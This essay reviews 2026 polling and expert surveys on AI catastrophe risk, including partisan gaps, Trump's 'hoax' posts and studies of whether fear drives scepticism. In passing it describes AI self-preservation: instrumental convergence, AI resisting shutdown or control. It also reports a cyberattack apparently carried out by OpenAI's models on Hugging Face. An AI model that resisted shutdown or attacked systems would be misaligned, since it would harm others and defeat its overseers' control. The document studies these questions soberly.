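The gap is widest on the environment, which the parties were fighting over long before anyone polled about AI. The October poll shows the same pattern with economic inequality. In that poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would make inequality worse, a 30-point gap that is wider than the gaps on extinction or regulation. Some of the party difference over AI therefore seems to come from older disagreements about issues that AI affects. The parties have no such history of fighting over extinction, which may be why the gap there is smaller.

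### How certain the regulation gap is

A gap between two groups is less certain than a single percentage, because chance affects both figures. For Annenberg's question on regulation, the margin of error for the gap is

margin = 1.96 × √(*D* × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*₂])

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of Democrats and Republicans who said "too little", and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people interviewed. *D* is the *design effect*, which measures the precision lost when pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others to make the sample resemble the population. Annenberg's design effect was 1.67, so its 1,320 interviews gave about as much precision as 790 from a simple random sample.

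The gap between 80% of 643 Democrats and 58% of 515 Republicans is 22 points, with a margin of error of 6.8 points, so the true gap is probably between 15 and 29 points.

In an earlier Annenberg survey, from February and March, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little. Most people in both parties wanted more regulation, but the 24-point gap between them is too large to call negligible or to put down to chance. Coverage of Annenberg's polling has tended to play this gap down. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release on the survey, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), quotes an analyst who said the demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue", and ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* calls the demand "broadly shared".

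The same release has better evidence that AI is less partisan than other issues. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight; the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. But it is about three times the gap on whether the government had done too little, so people divide much more sharply when they are asked to compare the two leaders by name.

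The AI gaps can be put on the same scale as the correlations between party and belief in climate change. If the two parties are equal in size and independents are left out,

*r* = gap ÷ [2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))]

where the gap is a proportion and *p* is the average of the two parties' shares. The correlation with party comes to 0.24 for "too little" regulation and 0.17 for a high risk of extinction. For Gallup's 2026 figures on the human cause of warming, it is 0.63. Party then accounts for about 6% of the variation in views on AI regulation, 3% on extinction and 40% on the cause of climate change.

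### How the parties changed places

Until recently, Republicans were the more worried party. For Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), researchers compared six years of answers to a question about AI's increased use in daily life. These are the shares who felt more concerned than excited:

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Democrats minus Republicans |
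|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | −13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | −9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | 7 |

Concern about AI rose in both parties in 2023, then fell among Republicans and rose further among Democrats. Most of the change was among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties did not change their views significantly.

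The party gap on jobs also reversed, though only Democrats' views changed much. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In 2026, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thought so.

As with the climate gap, fear alone cannot easily explain why the two parties moved in opposite directions. Identity explains the pattern better, but so does trust in the president. The parties reached the same level of concern in 2025, the year Trump returned to the White House. People may worry less about a powerful technology when they trust the president who oversees it, without denying that it is dangerous. If this is the reason, the parties could change places again under a Democratic president.

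Pew's question also covers much more than catastrophe. A parent who dislikes chatbots in schools could say they are more concerned than excited without having thought about extinction.

Other research from the first half of 2026 also found party differences. In a spring poll by Fox News, 53% of Republicans had a favourable view of AI, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* on beliefs about AI's economic effects. The study found deep divisions that tended to follow existing political divides in North America, and suggests that politicians could easily exploit them. It did not concern catastrophe, but it shows that conditions favoured a party dispute before any president called the warnings false.

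### Trump's posts and the polls around them

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also called for caution. Trump responded on social media on 14 September, writing that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX", according to *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. He later suggested that the people calling for guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he also called a hoax.

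Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* counts six posts that day and says Trump accused Democrats of promoting fears about AI. This was a very clear party cue, telling Republicans that the warning was false, that Democrats were behind it, and that it was like another warning many of them already rejected.

If Republicans follow such cues, their concern should have fallen after 14 September. The best test would compare answers to the same question shortly before and after that date. No pollster seems to have published such a comparison by party for any question about the danger. Politico's interviews ran from 13 to 15 September, so some people answered before the posts and others after.

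The nearest substitutes are similar questions from different pollsters. In each pair below, the Democratic figure comes first.

| Answer | Before the posts | After the posts | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast | 71% and 66% (May–June) | 76% and 54% (September) | +17 |
| Too little regulation | 80% and 58% (June–July) | 80% and 54% (October) | +4 |
| Oppose a data centre nearby | 69% and 54% (June–July) | 81% and 58% (October) | +8 |

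All three gaps are wider after the posts, but only the first change is large. It came mostly from Republicans, whose share fell by 12 points. One would expect this fall if they were following Trump, but it is more striking because people had new reasons to worry that summer, such as the cyberattack that OpenAI's own models carried out in July on another AI company, Hugging Face. However, YouGov asked the first version of the question and AP-NORC the second, with different wording and samples, which could account for much of the change.

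The change on regulation is well within the margin of error. On data centres, Annenberg offered a neutral answer, which about a quarter of people chose. In the October poll, nearly everyone took a side on a similar question about the whole country. More people in both parties would therefore have expressed opposition in October even if nobody had changed their mind.

The October poll repeated one question from April, about which party people trusted to handle AI. In April, people were roughly split between the two parties. In October, 26% chose the Democrats, 19% chose the Republicans and 49% trusted neither. Trump's posts may have affected Republicans' views, but they did not give the party an advantage with the public on this question.

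Republicans are divided over Trump's approach to AI. About six in ten identify with his MAGA movement, and 80% of those approved of how he was handling AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. MAGA Republicans may be taking their view of AI from him, or they may approve of almost everything he does.

Republican opposition to data centres shows the limits of Trump's influence. He strongly supports building them, yet 58% of Republicans opposed one in their own community. Annenberg had already found Republican opposition rising from 39% to 54% between its two surveys in 2026. People can see a data centre and its effects on their area for themselves. They have no such direct evidence about extinction from AI, so party cues might matter more on that question.

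Some polls taken after the posts found little or no sign that Trump's message had affected opinion. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll from 16 to 18 September in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and their views did not closely follow party. After the November midterm elections, WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026) described a survey of voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey. More than 75% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats were concerned about misleading political content made with AI. Republicans were slightly more worried, perhaps because nobody had told them this problem was a hoax.

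Annenberg could run a better test because it interviewed 1,241 of the same people in both of its 2026 surveys. Interviewing them again would show whether individual Republicans had become less worried since September, and whether any change in the party's average came from people joining or leaving it.

### Republicans who want rules and Democrats who doubt extinction

In every poll in the first table that asked about regulation, a majority of Republicans wanted more or stricter rules. Republicans had also heard prominent people on their own side criticise AI. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, describes a January 2026 poll that showed voters statements about AI from well-known figures without naming the speakers. Voters agreed most with Pope Leo, who wanted AI's builders to "cultivate moral discernment", and next most with Josh Hawley,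 a Republican senator who said AI worked against the working man. They agreed least with the technology investor Marc Andreessen.

Voters did not know who was speaking, so their answers show which ideas appeal to them before party cues influence them. Republican leaders who want fewer rules for AI would have to change the minds of many of their own voters.

The political alliances are also unusual. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a September forum headlined by Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a far-right former Trump adviser. Both sides of the climate dispute had much clearer leaders by 2010, whereas a Republican who worries about AI can still find well-known conservatives who agree.

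Competition with China may explain some of the reluctance to slow AI down. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's finding that many Americans, particularly Trump's voters, see serious risks and also want to stay ahead of other countries. On the right, 61% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity but only 44% favoured a pause. At least 17% of voters on the right therefore saw the risk but did not favour a pause, whereas solution aversion would have led them to doubt the risk. The same calculation gives at least 14% of voters on the left, so this combination is not peculiar to conservatives.

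Democrats do not all accept warnings of extinction either. In the October poll, 63% of them thought AI was bad for society, but only 40% saw a high risk that it would end humanity. Some critics on the left dislike talk of extinction because they think it distracts from harm that AI companies are already doing. A person with this view could want strict regulation, oppose every new data centre and still be an AI risk sceptic. Neither loyalty to the Democrats nor sympathy for the industry would explain their scepticism.

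### A poll from Russia

Most of the published party figures are American, so they cannot show whether the same divide exists elsewhere. A Russian poll shows that people outside the United States also worry about losing control of AI. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* ("Most Russians call the threat of losing control over AI real", 2026) reports an online survey of 1,800 adults, held from 3 to 6 November.

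Of these, 18% said fears that AI could escape human control were definitely justified, and 41% said they probably were. Another 31% thought the fears exaggerated, and 10% were unsure. The newspaper's report gives the answers by age but not by politics. Among Russians over 60, 68% thought the fears were justified, compared with 49% of those under 30.

In the United States, younger people are usually more worried. In the October poll, 65% of Americans under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 or older. The questions differ, so the contrast may not be exact, but it suggests that age alone does not make people fear AI, and that what they hear about it in their own country may matter more.

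### Expecting extinction but ranking it low

Voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction seldom treat it as a leading political issue. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely, while 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

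This leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. They make up roughly 7% of everyone who expected extinction, though the share could be anywhere from about 4% to 11% because the published figures are rounded. Among the 73% of voters who did not think extinction likely, about 5% put AI in their top two, or 4% of all voters. Expecting AI to end humanity seems to make people only slightly more likely to treat it as a priority, if at all.

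The poll does not establish the title's claim that voters "don't care". They could choose only two issues, and someone may care a good deal about AI and still put the cost of living and health care first. So although the result resembles the implicatory denial that Norgaard found in Bygdaby, where people believed a warning but did little about it, it may not be the same thing.

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs offer an explanation that does not depend on denial. They argue that a danger stays theoretical for voters until they can see it affecting their own lives. Until then, the issue has what researchers call low *salience*, meaning that people seldom think about it when they make political choices. For example, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Jain also points to abortion, where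 polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it.

The two explanations predict different reactions. If these voters are in implicatory denial, thinking about extinction should upset them, and they should avoid the subject. If AI merely has low salience, they may feel little about it and have no reason to avoid it. The published results do not cover distress or avoidance, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

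Some voters may also have answered the extinction question without much thought. Rutgers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and they were right 48% of the time on average, about what they would get by guessing on true-or-false questions. People who use AI every day scored 49%, though 82% of them said they understood how it works. A person who knows this little about AI may call extinction likely in a survey and soon forget about it, and would have no need to deny a belief held so weakly.

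When pollsters ask directly about policy, many people support measures to address the danger. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 48% in Politico's poll supported a pause. These results are more consistent with people paying little attention to AI risk than with people denying it, though people can support a policy in a survey without giving anything up or thinking about the danger for long.

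For most of these voters, low salience is therefore the simpler explanation, though helplessness may contribute for some. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up the *Terminator* films when he spoke to the Associated Press about AI, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Norgaard heard almost the same thing about climate change in Bygdaby, and Theusch's remark is just as hard to interpret.

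## Why people doubt AI catastrophe: stated reasons and tests for fear

Experts disagree about AI catastrophe, so doubt about it needs less explanation than doubt about climate change, and sceptics' reasons deserve consideration before anyone asks whether fear or loyalty explains their doubt.

### How far apart the experts are

The largest survey of AI researchers on the subject, from 2023, had 2,778 respondents. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

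Estimates from well-known figures in the debate vary even more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists 0% from Yann LeCun, about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, and almost 100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. All five have spent years working on AI or its dangers, so inexperience can't explain why they disagree so much.

"P(doom)" is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating it, because no such catastrophe has ever happened. People also mean different things by "doom", which can include the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction.

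Some of the spread comes from arithmetic. Suppose that a catastrophe requires four steps: someone builds an AI that is smarter than people, it has goals of its own, those goals conflict with ours, and nobody can stop it. The probability is then

p(doom) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄

where each *p* is the chance of a step if the earlier ones have happened. A person who gives every step 90% arrives at 66%. At 50% per step the answer is about 6%, and at 20% it is 0.16%. Two people who differ by 30 points on each step, at 50% and 20%, therefore end up almost 40 times apart. The formula can also mislead, since it leaves out any route to catastrophe that skips one of the steps.

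The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict the future, has run several projects on this disagreement. Hadshar describes its 2022 tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* puts the tournament's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%. The experts' estimates were much higher than the superforecasters', and neither group moved far towards the other, even though the organisers designed the tournament to make them exchange arguments.

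The institute now runs a regular panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, split the variation in its forecasts into two parts:

total variation = average uncertainty within each expert's forecast + variation between experts

Each part made up about half of the total, so half of the variation would have remained even if every expert had been certain of their own forecast. Most of the forecasts also fell far short of claims by the heads of AI companies that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is imminent.

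In the panel's 2026 results, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. This counts against the idea that superforecasters worry less because they expect slower progress. The comparison with the 2022 tournament is loose, because the people and the date differ, but it suggests that someone can expect fast progress without expecting a catastrophe.

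The panel has since been asked directly about catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. That threshold is much lower than extinction, so their estimates are not directly comparable with the tournament's 3%.

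### What separates the worried from the unworried

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates of existential risk from AI. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Several concerned artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he defined as AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists.

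The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with eight of the statements, then the average rating in each profession.

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
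| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

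Field found the answers clustered. People who saw future AI as a tool also tended to think they could switch it off and that others overstated the danger, while people who saw it as an agent expected it to resist control. But the two camps overlap. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned and 43% thought the risks overstated, at least 20% must have thought both, which is consistent if they believed the danger was exaggerated but still needed somebody working on it.

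Unworried respondents also knew less about safety research. Field counted 63% of all respondents as unfamiliar with *instrumental convergence*, the idea that an AI would have reason to stay switched on and gain resources because both would help it reach almost any goal. Among people who knew about *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

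Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. That may be true of some people, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the statement that risks are overstated was only 0.23, so this knowledge accounts for about 5% of the variation in responses to the statement. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since a researcher who finds the danger implausible has little reason to read about it.

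The sample is also a problem, because only about one in ten of the people he emailed replied, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. There were probably only seven of them, since the averages in their column are all exact multiples of one-seventh.

Safety researchers gave the claim that AI risks are overstated a rating 1.7 points lower than academics did, a gap too large to attribute to chance, even in such a small sample. Professional loyalty could explain this, but people also choose safety research because they already think the danger is real.

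The influence of financial interest is harder to detect. If it were making people in industry dismiss the danger, we would expect their answers to differ from those of academics. They called the risks overstated slightly more often, but the difference of 0.3 points is no larger than chance would typically produce in groups of this size. They were also the least inclined to say that safety work wastes time.

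### Doubts about the path to superintelligence

The sceptics' main technical argument is that today's AI systems are not the kind that could be dangerous. One of Field's respondents wrote that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "are non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives." On this view, engineers could keep making systems more intelligent without ever making them autonomous. Another respondent did not think neural networks could ever produce AGI.

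People who believe in the danger reply that an AI that competently pursues a goal would usually have a reason to stay switched on, even without feelings or ambitions, because staying on helps with nearly any goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. The two sides therefore disagree about whether future systems will pursue goals over long periods, which is an engineering question that people can investigate.

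Other respondents objected to forecasting from trends. One pointed out that if transistors kept shrinking at their historical rate, they would eventually be smaller than the shortest meaningful length in physics. This respondent is right that exponential trends eventually stop. But a trend in AI would be dangerous if it lasted until the systems could do serious damage, and the transistor example does not show whether it would stop before then.

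Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. Kestin and Soares note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, more than a decade before forecasters predicted. This weakens the claim that AGI is too far away to worry about, which 42% of Field's sample accepted in a survey published in early 2025. It weakens the argument about goals much less, because a system can solve olympiad problems without wanting anything.

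An engineer could hold these technical doubts for bad reasons, but they are still arguments, and anyone can assess them without knowing who the engineer works for.

### Companies, present harms and China

Sceptics also say that talk of extinction suits the companies building AI and draws attention away from the harm their products already do. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites critics who make this argument. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that when people in rich countries treat extinction as the most important risk, investment in the digital economy increases and poorer countries bear the costs.

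The suspicion has some basis. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Such a warning can make a company's product sound powerful, and the company may hope to help write the rules. But academics signed the statement too, and a company that warns about its own product risks having regulators stop its sale. The critics' argument is about motives for the warning, so it cannot show that the warning is false.

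It also fits the view, common on the left, that large corporations are the main threat. One of Field's respondents thought the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways."

Some people argue that AI's present harms should come first. This argument overlaps with the one about companies but does not depend on it. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop discussing a future AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. A British House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. One of Field's respondents worried more about damage that builds up slowly, such as fake news and rising inequality.

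Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this argument in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who saw headlines about extinction did not consistently become less concerned about bias, misinformation or job losses, which people in every group thought more likely than a catastrophe. So fear of extinction does not seem to crowd out other worries among ordinary readers. The experiments could not show whether such fear leads governments and funders, which have limited time and money, to neglect present harms.

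The remaining disagreement is about priorities. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, suggests that a big enough danger deserves attention even if it is unlikely. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people equals eight million deaths on average. A sceptic can answer that nobody knows how to tell that chance from one in a million, which would mean 8,000 deaths on average. Both sides can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about what to fund.

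The argument about China concerns how to respond to AI risk. One of Field's respondents complained that the United States was copying Europe's restrictions while "enemy nations" overtook it. A stronger version is that if one country slows down alone, a rival will build the same dangerous systems a little later and gain power from them. The argument fits with national loyalty and also helps companies that want fewer rules.

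But someone can accept the argument about China and still expect a catastrophe, as many voters in the Politico poll seemed to. The argument leads to doubt only through solution aversion, in which people doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy. Researchers could test this as Campbell and Kay did for climate change, by varying the remedy between options such as an American pause and a treaty that also binds China. No published experiment appears to have done so.

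Only the technical doubts directly concern how likely a catastrophe is. A person can distrust the companies, care most about present harms and fear falling behind China while still thinking the chance of extinction is 20%. When sceptics offer one of these other reasons as evidence that the danger is small, motivated reasoning becomes a more plausible explanation of their doubt.

### Anxiety and belief in the danger

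If fear makes people disbelieve warnings about AI, the people most prone to anxiety should be the most dismissive. The few studies of anxiety and AI mostly suggest the opposite.

*Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 159 American adults about the "singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. People who feared it more also expected worse consequences, with a correlation of 0.51. Political orientation did not correlate significantly with any of the attitudes the researchers measured.

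Neither result is strong evidence. The fear scale is partly circular, like the climate anxiety scales, because one item is "I am concerned that artificial intelligence (AI) will surpass human intelligence and become uncontrollable." The questions about consequences covered matters such as loneliness, which are very different from extinction. The correlation between politics and expecting bad consequences was 0.14, but with only 159 people, the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.3, which is as strong as the link between party and belief in climate change.

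A general measure of temperament avoids the problem with the fear scale. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an online study in which people lower in neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or upset, took a more favourable view of AI's large-scale impact. If anxious people were protecting themselves by denying the danger, they should have had the more favourable view. But being anxious is different from being unable to bear anxiety, so a better test would use something like Jylhä's measure of how strongly people avoid anxiety.

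Two studies looked at anxiety about death or the meaning of life. *The Interplay Between AI Exposure, Attitudes Towards AI, AI Anxiety* (Ermut, 2024), a Turkish master's thesis, found no significant link between these anxieties and attitudes to AI. *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024) reports that 96% of 300 people in Saudi Arabia feared death in connection with AI.

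That 96% is hard to take at face value. The survey used a standard questionnaire, with items such as "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety," and added a phrase about recent AI development to the start of each one. But 143 of the 300 participants said they were unaware of recent AI developments such as ChatGPT, so their anxiety can hardly have been about AI. The survey also could not have shown whether anxious people deny the danger, because none of the questionnaire's 13 items is about how likely a catastrophe is.

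As with climate change, successful denial could also hide the fear that caused it, and a survey taken afterwards would miss it.

### The message test

Campaigners often say that people turn away from warnings of extinction because they cannot bear to think about death. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make this argument and support it with a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and extinction.

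Each participant answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages chosen at random, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling. One simple way to score a message from such choices is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least) ÷ times shown

Messages about jobs scored highest and messages about children also did well, while messages about extinction had the lowest average score. According to the paper's abstract, extinction came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

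These scores are only relative. Whenever one message gains a point, another loses one, so some theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people to sign a petition. The participants also judged what would make them act, not what they believed. Someone could think extinction quite likely and still be more willing to call a politician about their job than about extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure fear or thoughts of death, so the death-avoidance explanation is an inference. Their ranking of messages fits it poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring mass death to mind, but they did better than messages about extinction. In focus groups, people who responded to the theme of children repeatedly mentioned teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. If thinking about death put people off, these themes should have done badly too.

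The paper also offers explanations that don't involve dread. People struggle to grasp exponential growth, and they engage more easily with a danger they can connect to their own lives. The second explanation fits the ranking well and resembles Jain and Yank-Jacobs's proposal that AI has low salience for voters who expect extinction but rank AI low.

The case for death avoidance relies on terror management theory, which the climate experiments supported only weakly. The theory is also uncertain more generally. Rife (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, notes considerable ambiguity about the size of its effects and a debate over how long researchers should wait between reminding people of death and measuring the effects.

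### Extinction headlines and a Harvard audience

The three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi come closer to testing whether fear causes doubt, because they assigned people at random and measured belief. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, while a control group read none. If such warnings made people defensive, the first group should have rated AI as less capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did.

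It rated AI as more capable, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31, but after correction for the number of tests, that could have been due to chance. On average, the headlines therefore moved readers slightly towards belief and did not backfire.

The limits of the climate experiments apply here too. Headlines inform people as well as alarm them, five headlines are unlikely to cause much dread, and the average could hide a few people who reacted by dismissing the danger.

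Field tested a more emotional text on experts. He assigned each of them one of four passages, including a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Their opinions barely changed, whichever passage they read. Only 87 experts reached this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so he could have detected only a very large effect.

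The biggest change in belief came from a live event. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered a survey both before and after the event.

They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if its developers proceeded largely unimpeded. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 chose a higher range afterwards, 6 chose a lower one and 54 did not move. Kestin and Soares also broke the changes down by how much people had previously heard about the subject:

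| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who were new to the arguments changed their estimates the most, as one would expect if they were learning something. The fall in experts' estimates comes from two people, so it means very little. Familiarity with the subject also had no significant link with people's estimates before the event, which does not support Field's idea that knowing more makes people more worried.

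If doubt were simply a response to fear, an hour of hearing about the end of humanity should have lowered the audience's estimates of the risk, but the estimates rose. However, the event could not isolate the effect of fear, because the audience heard arguments, objections and a confident speaker together, and nobody measured how frightened they were. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. No comparison group heard the same arguments in a duller form, or a talk on something else.

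The audience was also unusual. Its members had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with "everyone dies" in its title. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was about 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023, although that survey did not ask respondents to assume unimpeded development. Beforehand, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier polls.

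People who cope with frightening subjects by avoiding them would have stayed at home, so the survey left out the people whose reactions would test the fear explanation. Others may have come but dropped out, since 40 people answered only the first survey.

No published study appears to have directly tested whether fear makes people disbelieve warnings about AI. Existing results count against the simple idea that frightening people about AI makes them deny the danger, but they provide almost no evidence about people who have already stopped engaging with the subject.

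A proper test would give everyone the same argument and vary only how frightening it felt, for example by adding a vivid story to one version. Many people have not yet made up their minds about AI, so researchers can still record who is frightened before they take a side, a chance that climate researchers mostly missed.

### What the cause of a belief can show

Suppose someone ran this test and found that half of all sceptics doubt the danger because it frightens them. Those sceptics' doubt would be poor evidence that AI is safe, but it would not be evidence that AI is dangerous, because a belief that comes from fear can still be true.

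Suppose Anna gives catastrophe a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. She hears a researcher dismiss it, and she thinks he is three times as likely to do so if the danger isn't real as if it is. By Bayes' rule, her odds fall to 1 to 27, or about 4%. She then learns that he would have dismissed the danger whatever the facts were, because he can't bear to think about it. His opinion is therefore no evidence either way, so she returns to 10%, and his fear gives her no reason to go higher.

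The same holds for a warning. If Anna hears a safety researcher predict catastrophe and trusts the researcher to the same degree, her estimate rises from 10% to 25%. If Anna then learns that the researcher would have said so anyway, to keep the respect of colleagues, her estimate returns to 10%, and she has no reason to go lower.

This reasoning applies to opinions that Anna has to take on trust, not to arguments she can check herself. If a frightened man points out that a trend cannot continue forever, his fear doesn't weaken the point. The causes of a belief therefore matter most for bare estimates such as p(doom), where people report a number and nobody can retrace how they reached it.

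Loyalty can also make agreement among many people weaker evidence. Experts who repeat their colleagues add as little as think tanks that repeat one another, and the same is true of people who sign a warning out of loyalty.

People who believe AI is dangerous may have motives too. Safety researchers earn their living by studying the danger, authors sell books about it, and company heads may gain from sounding powerful. Critics quoted in the *Washington Post* said claims about AI catastrophe "sound closer to a religion than research". Anxious people seem to be gloomier about AI, so fear may produce some belief in catastrophe as well as some doubt. Group values may also add to worry. *God or the Machine?* (2026) links religious belief to negative attitudes to AI in Chile and the United States, and suggests social identity as one possible reason.

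Writers on both sides tend to look for psychological causes only behind their opponents' views. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that much of the public may be by nature unable to engage with a message about extinction, and that people in AI safety, themselves included, are unusual in being able to face it. An unsympathetic reader could argue from the same evidence that people in AI safety are unusually ready to believe such messages, and neither explanation helps to settle how dangerous AI is.

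A fairer test is whether a person's estimate changes when the evidence does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in which 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger worked on the question together. In a project like this, each participant could write down which events in the next few years would raise or lower their estimate, and by how much. The organisers could later check who had changed their estimate as promised. A sceptic might promise to worry more if AI began to resist shutdown. If it did and he didn't worry more, others would have reason to discount his opinion. The same would be true of a believer who named a year by which AI should have become dangerous and, when that year passed without it happening, named a later one.
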